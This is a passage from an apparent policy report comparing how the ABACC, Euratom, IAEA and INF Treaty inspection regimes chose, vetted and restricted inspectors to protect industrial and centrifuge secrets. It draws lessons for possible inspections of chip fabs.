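Crossing also can't stop the two governments from colluding, for instance by agreeing to ignore each other's secret programmes. Other countries would want some assurance against this, and IAEA inspectors, who work alongside ABACC's, provide it.

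The two countries had also built some trust before ABACC existed. President José Sarney of Brazil visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited a Brazilian one at Iperó the next year. ABACC's inspectors therefore went into places that each government had already decided it could show the other. This makes it hard to tell how much of ABACC's success comes from having each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and how much from the politics that made this acceptable.

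### What binds ABACC's own inspectors?

Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement that created ABACC on 18 July 1991 (IAEA, *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). It forbids inspectors, Secretariat staff and members of the Commission from revealing confidential information that they acquire through their work, even after they stop working for the system. This includes industrial and commercial information as well as the features of each country's nuclear programme. ABACC itself may not release such information without the countries' consent.

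This duty is fairly broad. It covers confidential industrial information, so Brazil doesn't have to show that a valve design is a state secret. On paper, the engineer who answers her colleague's question about the valve would be in breach.

Enforcement is weaker. The agreement leaves each country to set the penalties for its own nationals under its own law, wherever the breach takes place. If the engineer took a Brazilian design home, Argentine law would determine her punishment, and Argentine authorities would presumably have to pursue the case. But Argentina might have benefited from the theft, or even ordered it. An honest government would prosecute a thief who acted on her own, if only to protect its own access to Brazil, but nobody should expect a government to prosecute its own spy.

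Brazil could still complain to Argentina or raise the matter in the Commission. If it could show that the Argentine state was responsible for a serious breach, it could suspend or end the agreement. That would be a drastic response to one inspector, because Brazil would also lose its own inspections in Argentina.

Removing an inspector whom Brazil merely distrusts should be simpler, but the procedure is less clear. Argentina can presumably withdraw its own nominee. Brazil can object through its two members of the Commission, but once the inspector is on the list, a Commission split two against two might be unable to remove her. In practice, the Secretariat could stop calling her. It used only 28 of the 47 Argentines in 2024, so leaving one out would barely affect its work and would embarrass nobody.

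While on a mission, the engineer takes her instructions from the Secretariat, not from her employer or government. The common system also has General Procedures, a rulebook for how the two countries account for nuclear material and how ABACC inspects it. These rules help keep an inspection to its purpose, but they depend on the operator noticing when an inspector strays, which is difficult when she has a legitimate reason to look at much of the plant.

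### The separate rules for IAEA inspectors

IAEA inspectors often enter the same plants on the same day, but under a different treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, which was signed in December 1991 and took effect in March 1994. The treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) contains more detailed protections for secrets. These protections restrict the IAEA and its staff but place no duty of secrecy on an Argentine working for ABACC.

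Article 4 requires safeguards to avoid hampering the two countries' economic and technological development, and to take account of the IAEA's duty to preserve technological secrets. Under Article 5, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect confidential information. It may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work. The Board may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the countries concerned agree.

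Article 7 is meant to reduce how much secret information the IAEA receives. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. If Argentina or Brazil regards a design as particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be willing to examine it on that country's premises or at ABACC, and the country doesn't have to send a copy to Vienna. Nobody can then steal the design from the IAEA's files, but an inspector who has studied it still knows what it showed.

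Article 8 gives the two countries an explicit right to refuse inspectors. The IAEA needs their consent, through ABACC, before it can designate an inspector. They can object when the IAEA proposes someone or at any time afterwards, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

This is a much clearer veto than the host has over the other country's ABACC inspectors. A government can reject someone because of a previous employer, a suspicious contact or simply nationality, and the article doesn't require a reason. However, a government with something to hide can also reject the inspectors it thinks most likely to find it. Referral to the Board discourages this, but probably only after several refusals.

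Sending two agencies together may also protect secrets. If an Argentine inspector strayed from the inspection to look at a machine, the Brazilian operator would be present and, on a joint inspection, so would an IAEA inspector from a third country. The IAEA inspector is there to check uranium but might well notice. However, each extra inspector is another person who could leak secrets.

### Euratom's career officials

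Six countries founded Euratom in 1957: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Euratom's inspectors check that users of nuclear material don't divert it from its declared purpose. Their checks cover civil plants in France, which has nuclear weapons, but the treaty excludes material that a country is processing or storing for defence.

Article 82 of the Euratom Treaty makes the Commission responsible for recruiting inspectors, and no government has to nominate them. The EU's ordinary staff rules apply. The Commission recruits from as many member states as it can, but may not reserve a post for a particular nationality. Officials may not take instructions from any government, including their own. The inspectors work from Luxembourg, and the Commission pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

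A Euratom inspector who hopes to spend 20 years at the Commission would risk that career and part of a pension by leaking. An ABACC inspector who lost her appointment for leaking would still have her main job, and her employer might have welcomed the leak. Because Euratom inspectors work full-time, they also don't return to a competitor's factory after each visit.

This separation isn't perfect. A new inspector may have come from a nuclear company and still have friends there. Officials also leave, and for two years afterward they must tell the Commission about any new job. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. This rule slows the movement of secrets to industry, but it is hard to enforce against someone who leaves the EU, or who takes an innocent-looking job and gives advice on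 the side.

Euratom's full-time inspectors also see more than ABACC's. Over a decade, a Euratom inspector might visit fuel plants in several countries and learn how competing companies solve the same problem. An ABACC inspector visits plants in only one foreign country, and not very often. A foreign intelligence service might therefore learn more by recruiting one Euratom inspector than by recruiting several from ABACC.

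#### Who vets them?

The Commission's security rules require officials to be authorised before they handle information the EU classifies as confidential or above. The official's home country normally does the background check, and the Commission then decides whether to grant the authorisation. If a Slovak inspector arrives at a French plant, France relies on Slovakia's investigation of the inspector's finances, contacts and past.

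Relying on a home government's check is reasonable if the countries are allies who already exchange secrets. The check is meant to find people whom a hostile service could bribe or blackmail, or who have lied about their connections. It offers no protection against the home government itself, because a member state that wanted to place an agent among the inspectors would itself certify the agent as trustworthy.

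#### May they inspect their own country?

The Euratom Treaty has no equivalent of ABACC's requirement that inspectors go only to the other country. Nothing in Articles 81 and 82 or the general staff rules forbids a German inspector to work in Germany, although managers could still avoid such assignments in practice.

Euratom has less need than ABACC to bar inspectors from plants in their own country. It has 27 member states, so most inspectors sent to a given plant will be foreigners anyway, and the Commission can mix nationalities within a team. Compared with an ABACC inspector working in the other country, a German sent to a German plant would have less reason to take secrets home, because they would already be in Germany, but more reason to go easy on a former employer.

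### What a Euratom inspector may see, and what must stay secret

Under Article 81, the Commission must consult a member state before sending an inspector there for the first time. That consultation covers all of the inspector's later visits to plants in that state.

The Commission consults France about an inspector, but France has no formal veto. The Commission would probably hesitate to send someone whom the French government had seriously accused of spying, since it needs French cooperation every day. But France would have to persuade the Commission, whereas Argentina or Brazil can simply reject an IAEA inspector.

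The treaty also lets inspectors enter any relevant place at any time, see the data and speak to anyone whose job involves the nuclear material or equipment under safeguards. This access must be necessary for applying safeguards, so a company could refuse to discuss its prices, but it would find it harder to withhold a flow diagram that shows where uranium enters and leaves a process.

If the member state asks, its officials may accompany the inspectors and watch what they do, provided the officials don't delay or obstruct the work. The state can't put off an inspection by failing to provide an escort. In practice the operator's staff would usually be there as well, if only for safety.

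If a state or company refuses entry to inspectors, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue its own written order and seek the President's approval afterwards. Once an order is issued, the state must make sure the inspectors get in. This power works because member states accept the Court's authority. The process gives a company worried about its secrets only a few days to make its case.

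A Commission regulation adopted in 2025, replacing one from 2005, sets out much of the routine. Operators must describe the basic technical characteristics of their plants, keep accounts of nuclear material and report changes in their stocks. The Commission therefore holds much sensitive information before an inspector visits, and must protect its files as well as supervise its staff. Because the regulation is subordinate to the treaty, it can't give member states a veto over inspectors or take away the access that Article 81 grants.

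The main secrecy duty, in Article 194 of the treaty, applies to officials and anyone else who learns protected information through dealings with Euratom, and it continues after the job ends. Each member state must treat a breach as if it had harmed its own protected secrets, and must prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another member state concerned asks it to. So if an Italian inspector leaked Dutch secrets and went home, Italy would have to prosecute if the Netherlands asked.

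This partly fixes the weakness in ABACC's rule, which lets the leaker's own country decide the punishment. Italy might still investigate half-heartedly, particularly if an Italian company had gained. But the Netherlands would have a treaty right to demand a prosecution, and the Commission could take Italy to court for ignoring the demand. The Commission could also dismiss the inspector, and perhaps reduce their pension, without relying on Italian prosecutors. Officials have immunity for official acts, though the Commission can waive it. Selling secrets is probably not an official act, but a dispute over this could delay a case.

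Article 194 also leaves a gap for industrial espionage, because it protects only information that a member state or an EU institution has placed under a security system. An enrichment design would normally qualify, but a company's method for making fuel pellets with fewer cracks might be worth a lot of money even if no authority has classified it. The staff rules cover such a method, because they forbid officials to disclose anything non-public that they learn at work, even after they leave. However, a breach leads to discipline by the Commission and doesn't trigger the treaty's duty to prosecute. National trade secret laws might fill some of the gap. ABACC's duty explicitly covers industrial and commercial information but gives the victim less power to enforce it.

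### Would anyone hear about a leak?

It is hard to test these rules by counting the inspectors who have leaked industrial secrets, because even a complete absence of public accusations at ABACC or Euratom would be weak evidence that none had. In 2024, ABACC's Secretariat reported no evidence that either country had broken its commitments under the bilateral agreement, but that conclusion concerns the peaceful use of nuclear material and doesn't show whether inspectors kept industrial secrets to themselves.

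One reason is that the victim may never find out. If the Argentine engineer describes a Brazilian valve to a colleague, Brazil won't notice anything missing. Years later an Argentine plant might use a similar valve, but its engineers could have thought of it themselves or found it in a journal.

A government that did find out might still keep quiet, because a public accusation could endanger both the secret and inspections that the government values. It would often be easier to raise the matter privately with the other government and make sure that the inspector never came back. At most, outsiders would see that a name was missing from the next year's list.

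In June 1981, shortly after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the American IAEA inspector Roger Richter resigned and told a US Senate committee that the agency's safeguards would not stop Iraq from secretly making plutonium there. People know about Richter because he wanted to change policy and testified in public. If he had quietly described Iraqi equipment to an American company, there might be no record of it.

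A clean record would prove little. Suppose inspectors make 100 visits to sensitive plants and no leak becomes known. If every leak became known, a standard rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials) would give an upper limit of about 3 / 100 = 3% on the chance of a leak per visit, with 95% confidence. If only one leak in ten became known, the limit would be 3 / (100 × 0.1) = 30%. The true rate could be close to zero in both cases, but in the second, the record would also be consistent with leaks on a quarter of visits. Nobody knows what fraction of leaks becomes known, and for secrets that people carry in their heads it could easily be below one in ten.

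The written rules are therefore a better guide to how the two systems differ than any count of known leaks would be.

| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | The nuclear industry of the inspector's own country; ABACC calls inspectors in for missions | The European Commission, full time |
| **Nationality rule** | Argentines inspect only in Brazil, Brazilians only in Argentina | Normally an EU national; the treaty doesn't forbid inspecting one's own country |
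| **Host veto** | Indirect, through the host's two members of the Commission that appoints inspectors | None; the European Commission consults the host once, before the inspector's first assignment there |
| **Escort** | The plant's operator, always | State officials if the host asks, provided they don't delay the inspection |
| **Secrecy duty** | Covers industrial, commercial and other confidential information; continues after the work ends | The treaty covers information under a security system, and staff rules cover other non-public information; both continue after the job ends |
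| **Sanction** | Penalties set by the inspector's own country | Prosecution by a member state for breaching the treaty duty; the Commission can also dismiss the inspector |

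## How were centrifuge designs kept from nuclear inspectors?

Uranium enrichment plants are the nuclear sites most like a chip fab. A competitor could use their centrifuge designs to make cheaper reactor fuel, and a government could use them to make bombs, yet inspectors have to check what the plants do with those centrifuges. In 2009 the European enrichment company Urenco held a conference for plant operators, inspectors and officials from 13 countries. Friend's summary for the company, *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009*, reports that the participants agreed that centrifuge technology had to remain a state secret, and that this was hard to reconcile with the curiosity a good inspector needs. Operators have mostly dealt with this conflict by hiding the centrifuges' sensitive parts from all inspectors, whoever they work for.

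### What inspectors have to check

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily in a reactor or a bomb. Most reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. A centrifuge plant feeds uranium gas into tall cylinders, each with a rotor spinning very fast inside. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the rotor wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so pipes join many machines into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The plant collects enriched uranium at one end and the depleted remainder, called tails, at the other.

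An operator could use the same centrifuges to make bomb material by rearranging the pipes or by putting enriched gas through again. It could also steal some of the declared uranium or secretly enrich undeclared uranium. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the production of highly enriched uranium (20% or above) containing 25 kg of uranium-235, according to Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. For less enriched material, it aims to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year.

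Inspectors can check the declared uranium without seeing a centrifuge, because what goes in must come out:

F = P + W and F·x<sub>F</sub> = P·x<sub>P</sub> + W·x<sub>W</sub>

F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in one of them. Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium at 0.71% and produces a 3.5% product and 0.3% tails. It should have 10,000 × (0.71 − 0.3) / (3.5 − 0.3) ≈ 1,280 kg of product. An inspector can check that figure against the cylinders in the storage yard.

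Undeclared uranium is harder to catch because it never enters the accounts. If the operator secretly brings in an extra cylinder and takes away the product, the declared uranium still balances. Inspectors could compare the plant's output with its capacity, but they would need to know how much each centrifuge can separate, which is one of the secrets. If they believed a plant could do 100,000 units of separative work a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort) when it could do 125,000, they would miss 25,000 units. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Milhollin and Palmer, 2004) assumes roughly 3,500 units per bomb, so the hidden capacity would be enough for about seven bombs a year. Inspectors would face the same problem in a fab, where they need the number of scanner passes per wafer to work out capacity, but that number is secret.

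So somebody has to look at the cascades, or at least put instruments on them.

### The bargain over the cascade halls

For years, centrifuge plant operators wouldn't let inspectors inside. Demetrius Perricos, a former IAEA official, describes an early attempt in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US government laboratory. The IAEA sent an American inspector from the US Department of Energy to Urenco's Dutch plant at Almelo, and the operator refused him entry. Perricos says that inspectors who stayed outside could give no assurance that uranium wasn't being diverted or enriched further than declared.

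Disagreements like this delayed a common approach for over a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). The six countries with centrifuge technology that were willing to negotiate set up the project with the IAEA and Euratom in November 1980. They were the United States, Japan, Australia and Urenco's three partner countries (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands).

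All six were on friendly terms, but the talks were still difficult. Walker found that the three Urenco countries struggled for the first year to agree on a joint position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. Because the partners shared their technology, a Dutch concession could have exposed British and German secrets. An American concession to chip inspectors could expose TSMC's secrets in a similar way.

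The United States contributed a study of how inspectors might check a centrifuge plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and aims, and narrowed them to ten example strategies. In one method they examined, plant staff would carry the IAEA's sealed radiation detectors through the hall while the inspector waited outside the sensitive areas. The plant would need almost no warning, because it would not have to hide anything before the inspection.

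But the inspector would need proof that the staff had taken the detector to the right pipe and used it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought this was the most technically difficult option and possibly unworkable. A radiation detector also couldn't confirm that the pipes ran where the plans showed them, so the group relied on visual checks for that.

The project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel 1984) presents this as the best way to make inspections credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators. Inspectors could arrive without warning, but only a limited number of times a year, which in practice has usually meant 4 to 12 visits, depending on the plant's size. The operator has usually admitted them to the hall within two hours of a request.

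The two-hour delay gives an operator time to hide a design but not a serious violation. Two hours is normally enough to lock away drawings, close up a machine under repair or cover an exposed part. An operator who had rearranged a cascade to make bomb material would probably need much longer to put the pipes back.

Inside the hall, inspectors look for undeclared points where uranium could enter or leave, undocumented pipes and changes to the declared layout. The IAEA's guide for designers of enrichment plants suggests fixed inspection routes that keep sensitive equipment out of view but let inspectors see the piping. It accepts shrouding, such as curtains or covers, only where keeping inspectors away from a location wouldn't protect the secret well enough.

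Inspectors also can't take much away. Operators or national authorities typically forbid IAEA video cameras in the cascade halls, according to Durst and colleagues. Sensitive drawings and photographs usually stay at the plant, in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities both seal so that either side can tell if the other has opened it.

The project also limited what inspectors would learn from their instruments. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* describes a "go/no-go" test of the gas in the pipes, which only has to show whether its enrichment is below 20%. Inspectors don't need exact readings to rule out highly enriched uranium, and such readings from several points in a cascade might help an expert work out how well the machines perform. However, Friend reports that the British version of the instrument became unreliable and went out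 of use in 2008, and that many people at the 2009 conference thought the results were hardly worth the effort.

Since 1996 inspectors have also been able to wipe surfaces in the halls and send the samples to a laboratory. Tiny particles of uranium escape even in normal operation, so the samples can show that a plant has previously enriched uranium too far. Inspectors don't need to see the machines for this test, but particles carried in from elsewhere can cause a false alarm.

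The six countries spent two years negotiating how often inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls and what they could do there. The project doesn't appear to have restricted which nationalities could enter, but hosts could already reject a proposed IAEA inspector under ordinary safeguards agreements.

### Brazil covers its centrifuges

Brazil took no part in the project, and its navy developed its own centrifuges. In 2000 the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) hired the navy to equip a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil said the machines were unique because they used two magnetic bearings instead of one. A typical centrifuge has a magnetic bearing at the top, while the bottom of the rotor turns on a fine needle. Replacing the needle with a second magnetic bearing would remove that point of contact and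 reduce friction and wear.

Brazilian officials claimed their centrifuges were 25% more efficient than existing ones, according to Daphne Morrison, then a research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Outsiders could not check this claim because the secrecy protecting the design also hid how well the centrifuges performed.

Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil feared the usual two hours' notice of an inspection wouldn't be long enough to shield the sensitive parts of its centrifuges. A plant with a few exposed parts could cover them while inspectors waited at the gate, but Brazil wanted to hide a feature of every centrifuge in the hall.

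When IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in early 2004, they found panels hiding the centrifuges' rotors and outer casings. According to Morrison, Brazil refused full visual access in February and March, while the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* dates a restricted visit to April. Brazil argued that inspectors didn't need to see the centrifuges, since they could check everything that entered and left the plant.

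Milhollin and Palmer objected that, with a screen in the way, inspectors would struggle to rule out a hidden supply of uranium feeding the centrifuges. Brazil could then build up a secret stock while the IAEA believed the plant was less efficient than it was. The two critics also warned that Iran, which was building its own enrichment plant, could demand the same treatment, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave no legal ground for refusing one country what the IAEA had allowed another. American negotiators would have to consider a similar risk before covering any equipment in Arizona, since China would presumably claim the same right in Shanghai.

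The dispute went on until November. On 19 October three IAEA officials visited Resende and reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves, though other parts stayed hidden. Inspectors returned on 16 November to confirm information Brazil had supplied. On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow credible inspections and protect Brazil's commercial secrets.

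The terms are confidential, so outsiders know them only from unofficial accounts. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module, which was to hold four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. Presumably the new casings would hide the bearings, making separate panels unnecessary. Morrison cites a report that Brazil also agreed to make the existing panels smaller. According to both accounts, the IAEA got additional monitoring where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

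The compromise was possible because inspectors most needed to see the pipes, which show where uranium can go, while Brazil most wanted to hide the bearings, which help explain how the machine spins. If inspectors can follow the pipes and watch the declared feed points, a secret supply of uranium has to reach the centrifuges somewhere behind a panel, and smaller panels leave fewer places for that. But smaller panels don't reveal how much the machines can separate, so hidden capacity remained a problem.

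### What could the Argentine inspectors see?

Brazil had been covering centrifuges long before the argument over Resende. Its navy opened a pilot enrichment plant in 1988 at the Aramar research centre in Iperó. Milhollin and Palmer wrote in October 2004 that the IAEA had let the navy shield a group of centrifuges at a pilot plant for several years. Brazil used this in its defence, asking why inspectors couldn't certify Resende without seeing the machines if they had been able to do so at the pilot plant.

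Critics replied that Resende was much bigger. Some uranium always sticks inside pipes and equipment, and no measurement is exact, so the accounts never balance perfectly. Suppose they can be wrong by 0.5% of the uranium-235 that passes through a plant each year. In a pilot plant handling 50 kg, 0.25 kg could go unaccounted for, too little to matter much. In a commercial plant handling 2,500 kg, the figure could be 12.5 kg, half the amount in the IAEA's target for highly enriched uranium. A cover acceptable in a small plant might therefore hide too much in a large one.

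ABACC's Argentine inspectors also had to check Brazil's enrichment plants. No public account appears to establish exactly what they could see at Aramar or Resende. The panels probably hid the same parts from them as from the IAEA, since it would be hard on a joint inspection to show a bearing to one inspector and hide it from another.

The two agencies train their inspectors together, which suggests that they have similar access today. In December 2025, ABACC held the practical part of a course for both agencies' inspectors at Resende, with speakers from the navy's technology centre and from INB. This training is weaker evidence about access in 2004, and Brazil could have given Argentine officials a private look.

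Brazil had a good commercial reason to hide its centrifuges from Argentine inspectors. Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu used gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs far more electricity, so an Argentine engineer could have taken home valuable information about an efficient centrifuge. By 2004 the two countries had been partners in ABACC for 13 years. If the panels did apply to Argentines, Brazil still thought it needed the panels after all those years of exchanging inspectors.

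### Were the covers hiding stolen technology?

Milhollin and Palmer doubted that Brazil really feared a leak from the IAEA, which had a long history of protecting commercial information. They suspected Brazil was more worried about revealing where it had got its secrets, since an inspector who saw the centrifuges might recognise a Urenco design.

Milhollin and Palmer's main evidence was the case of Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of MAN Technologie, a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested him in December 1996, when Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. A German court convicted him of treason over those sales in 1999. Milhollin and Palmer say there was evidence that Schaab and other experts had helped Brazil too.

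Squassoni and Fite also mention persistent rumours that Brazil had secretly obtained Urenco's G-2 centrifuge design, or another design from Pakistan. According to Morrison, the former US defence official Henry Sokolski reportedly told a Brazilian newspaper that people at the IAEA suspected a link to the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's black market. Brazil denied all of this, and its science minister, Eduardo Campos, said the technology was 100% Brazilian.

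That was probably an exaggeration, because Brazil had certainly received some foreign help. Morrison describes technicians who had trained in Germany and a special West German lathe that Brazil reportedly imported in secret to make centrifuge parts. But a foreign lathe and a visit from Schaab don't show that the machines at Resende were copies. Brazil could also have wanted both to protect an invention and to conceal a source, for example if its engineers had put a new bearing on a rotor based on someone else's design.

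An inspector would have needed to know Urenco's machines well to tell by looking whether Brazil's centrifuges drew on their design. That inspector would also have been among the best able to understand anything new in Brazil's design, and so among the most dangerous to admit. SMIC might face the same suspicion if it covered a machine whose origin American officials wanted to trace.

### Khan took the designs as an employee

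Khan, who committed the most damaging known theft of centrifuge designs, was a contractor's employee, not an inspector. In 1972 Khan, a metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He had passed a security check, but for less sensitive work than he ended up doing. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German documents about a newer centrifuge into Dutch, which gave him a reason to read the designs closely.

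Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities hadn't properly served him with a summons. In 2004, as Squassoni and Fite recount, he admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

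Khan had left the Netherlands more than a year before the IAEA's safeguards agreement covering the country took effect in 1977, so Almelo's later refusal to let an inspector into the cascade hall could not have prevented the loss of the designs. A panel over a centrifuge would not have stopped him either, because he had the documents. Drawings can specify the rotor's materials and its dimensions to a fraction of a millimetre, details that a person walking past a closed casing can't see.

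Schaab was also an insider, as were the people who allegedly took Samsung's recipes to CXMT. An inspector with the same documents could have done similar harm, so these thefts don't show that inspectors are harmless. That is a good reason to keep sensitive drawings in a sealed enclosure at the plant instead of in the inspectorate's files.

### Did covers protect more than the choice of inspectors?

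Concealment was probably the main protection for centrifuge designs against inspectors. Brazil had a say in which inspectors the two agencies sent, but still covered the machines. The Hexapartite countries could reject IAEA inspectors, but still limited visits to the cascade halls. None of these governments seems to have believed that careful selection of inspectors was enough to protect a design.

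Hosts had good reasons to cover their centrifuges. If no inspector can see the bearing, the host doesn't need to work out which of them is a spy. A cover also protects against an honest inspector who later says too much to a colleague, and it doesn't depend on another government to prosecute anyone. Khan had passed a security check, but he then saw material it was never meant to clear him for.

The people who ran the plants still cared who the inspectors were. Friend reports that Euratom's staff had security clearance and the IAEA's did not, and that some people at the 2009 conference asked how anyone could trust uncleared inspectors with sensitive information. Their concern was reasonable, because inspectors always see something. For example, the most a centrifuge can separate is proportional to the length of its rotor, so an expert could learn a little from the height of the casing. Clearance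 offers some protection for what a cover leaves visible. But participants at the same conference agreed that inspections should follow the need-to-know principle, under which even a person with clearance sees only what the job requires.

Covers also don't protect a design that can be worked out from data. Some people at the conference feared that detailed monitoring of the gas flowing through the cascades would reveal how the centrifuges worked, even if no inspector entered the hall. Many also objected to sending data automatically to the IAEA in Vienna, where people unknown to the host government might read it.

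Nobody can say how many leaks the covers prevented. There appears to be no public case of an inspector stealing a centrifuge design, but that is weak evidence that the covers worked. Better evidence is that the plants' owners accepted inspectors they hadn't chosen, as long as the inspectors couldn't see inside the machines.

The IAEA could accept this because it had other ways to track the uranium. Inspectors could weigh it before it entered a cascade, measure it through the wall of a pipe and test it again when it came out. When Brazil hid its bearings, the IAEA could partly compensate by adding monitoring where the gas went in and out.

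## What happened when rivals inspected each other?

Argentina and Brazil were already building trust when they set up ABACC, and the six countries that negotiated access to centrifuge halls were on friendly terms. The United States and China would be closer to the position of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, when the two signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while still spying on each other. The treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles and let each country station inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. Since then, inspectors have counted American and Russian warheads, inspected chemical plants thousands of times, and searched for banned weapons in Iraq, where American intelligence used the inspections as cover.

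### At the gates of two missile plants

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official US history, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km northeast of Moscow where the Soviet Union assembled missiles. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Both teams could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but neither could enter the plant.

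Staying outside was enough because the inspectors only needed to know what came out. Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but which closely resembled the banned SS-20. The two missiles travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The treaty therefore let the Americans X-ray the railcars and choose eight canisters a year to look inside.

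Opening eight randomly chosen canisters a year can deter large-scale cheating without revealing much. If a plant ships 80 canisters a year and ten hold banned missiles, the chance that inspectors miss all ten is (70/80) × (69/79) × … × (63/73) ≈ 33%, so they would catch the cheating about two times in three. If only one canister held a banned missile, they would find it 10% of the time.

Soviet inspectors at Magna learned even less about the product. About 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates each week, and the inspectors measured only cargo big enough to be a Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists history says they used a tape measure and a fixed rod. A rival engineer would learn almost nothing about how to make a rocket motor by measuring its length.

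Watching a fab from the gate would be much harder, because chips are small. A standard box of 25 wafers fits in the boot of a car. At 60 large AI dies per wafer, it holds 1,500 dies, before subtracting defective ones. Inspectors outside a fab would have to search nearly every vehicle, and probably people's bags, or use cameras to watch the wafers inside.

Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the treaty took effect. The United States opened the Hercules site mainly so that both countries would host inspectors. This gave each side a reason to treat its guests well, since a host that mistreated them could expect its own inspectors to suffer for it. When the American commanders at Votkinsk came home, they often flew to Utah to check how the Soviet team was being housed and escorted, because Soviet officials regularly raised the subject.

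### Who could come, and what could they do?

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let each government propose up to 200 resident inspectors for the plant gates and another 200 for short visits elsewhere. All had to be citizens of the country that sent them. The host could reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days just by calling the person unacceptable. For short visits, the protocol listed narrower grounds for rejection, such as a criminal offence or a past expulsion. The 1991 START treaty on long-range missiles kept a similar distinction. The distinction makes sense because a resident has years to make friends and study the neighbourhood, while an ordinary short inspection lasted about a day.

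The United States immediately used its right to reject inspectors. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988), Washington rejected eight Soviet candidates with past links to intelligence work, seven of whom were meant to live near Magna.

The Soviet Union reportedly rejected no Americans, even though the first two US commanders at Votkinsk had been military attachés in Moscow, a job that openly includes gathering military information. Perhaps Soviet counterintelligence preferred people it already knew. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials had a similar debate, because a known spy is easier to watch than an unknown replacement.

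The list system also limits the damage a false accusation can do. Under the protocol, a host that decided an inspector had broken the rules could have that person struck off the list and sent home immediately, without proving anything to a neutral judge. But the other government had many more approved names on its list, so removing one person didn't stop the inspections. A fab agreement would probably need a similar reserve, though it might be hard to find 200 people who understand leading-edge chipmaking and are willing to go.

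American counterintelligence concerns went well beyond the rocket plant. One official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had agents and listening posts on both US coasts but none in the middle of the country. Others worried that a Soviet engineer could buy parts at a local electronics shop and build an eavesdropping device in his private quarters, which American guards couldn't enter. Resident chip inspectors would raise the same problem, because some fabs are near military sites. Luke Air Force Base, which trains F-35 pilots, is in the Phoenix suburbs near TSMC's fabs, and one of Shanghai's shipyards builds aircraft carriers.

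The precautions were therefore mostly about what inspectors could carry and where they could go:

- The host examined all equipment on arrival and impounded anything that had no use in the inspection. Storage rooms had two locks, so neither side could open them alone.
- On short visits the host's escorts took any photographs, using a camera that printed two copies at once. Each side kept one.
- Resident inspectors could go up to 50 km from the plant, but only for leisure and with the escorts' permission.
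- At Magna, Soviet inspectors accepted invitations from local clubs and went to sports events, with American escorts driving them. They couldn't visit private homes.

Phyllis Sanders, a nurse with the American team, described its living conditions in the Soviet Union in a letter that appears in the Federation of American Scientists history. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving, and their hosts often refused.

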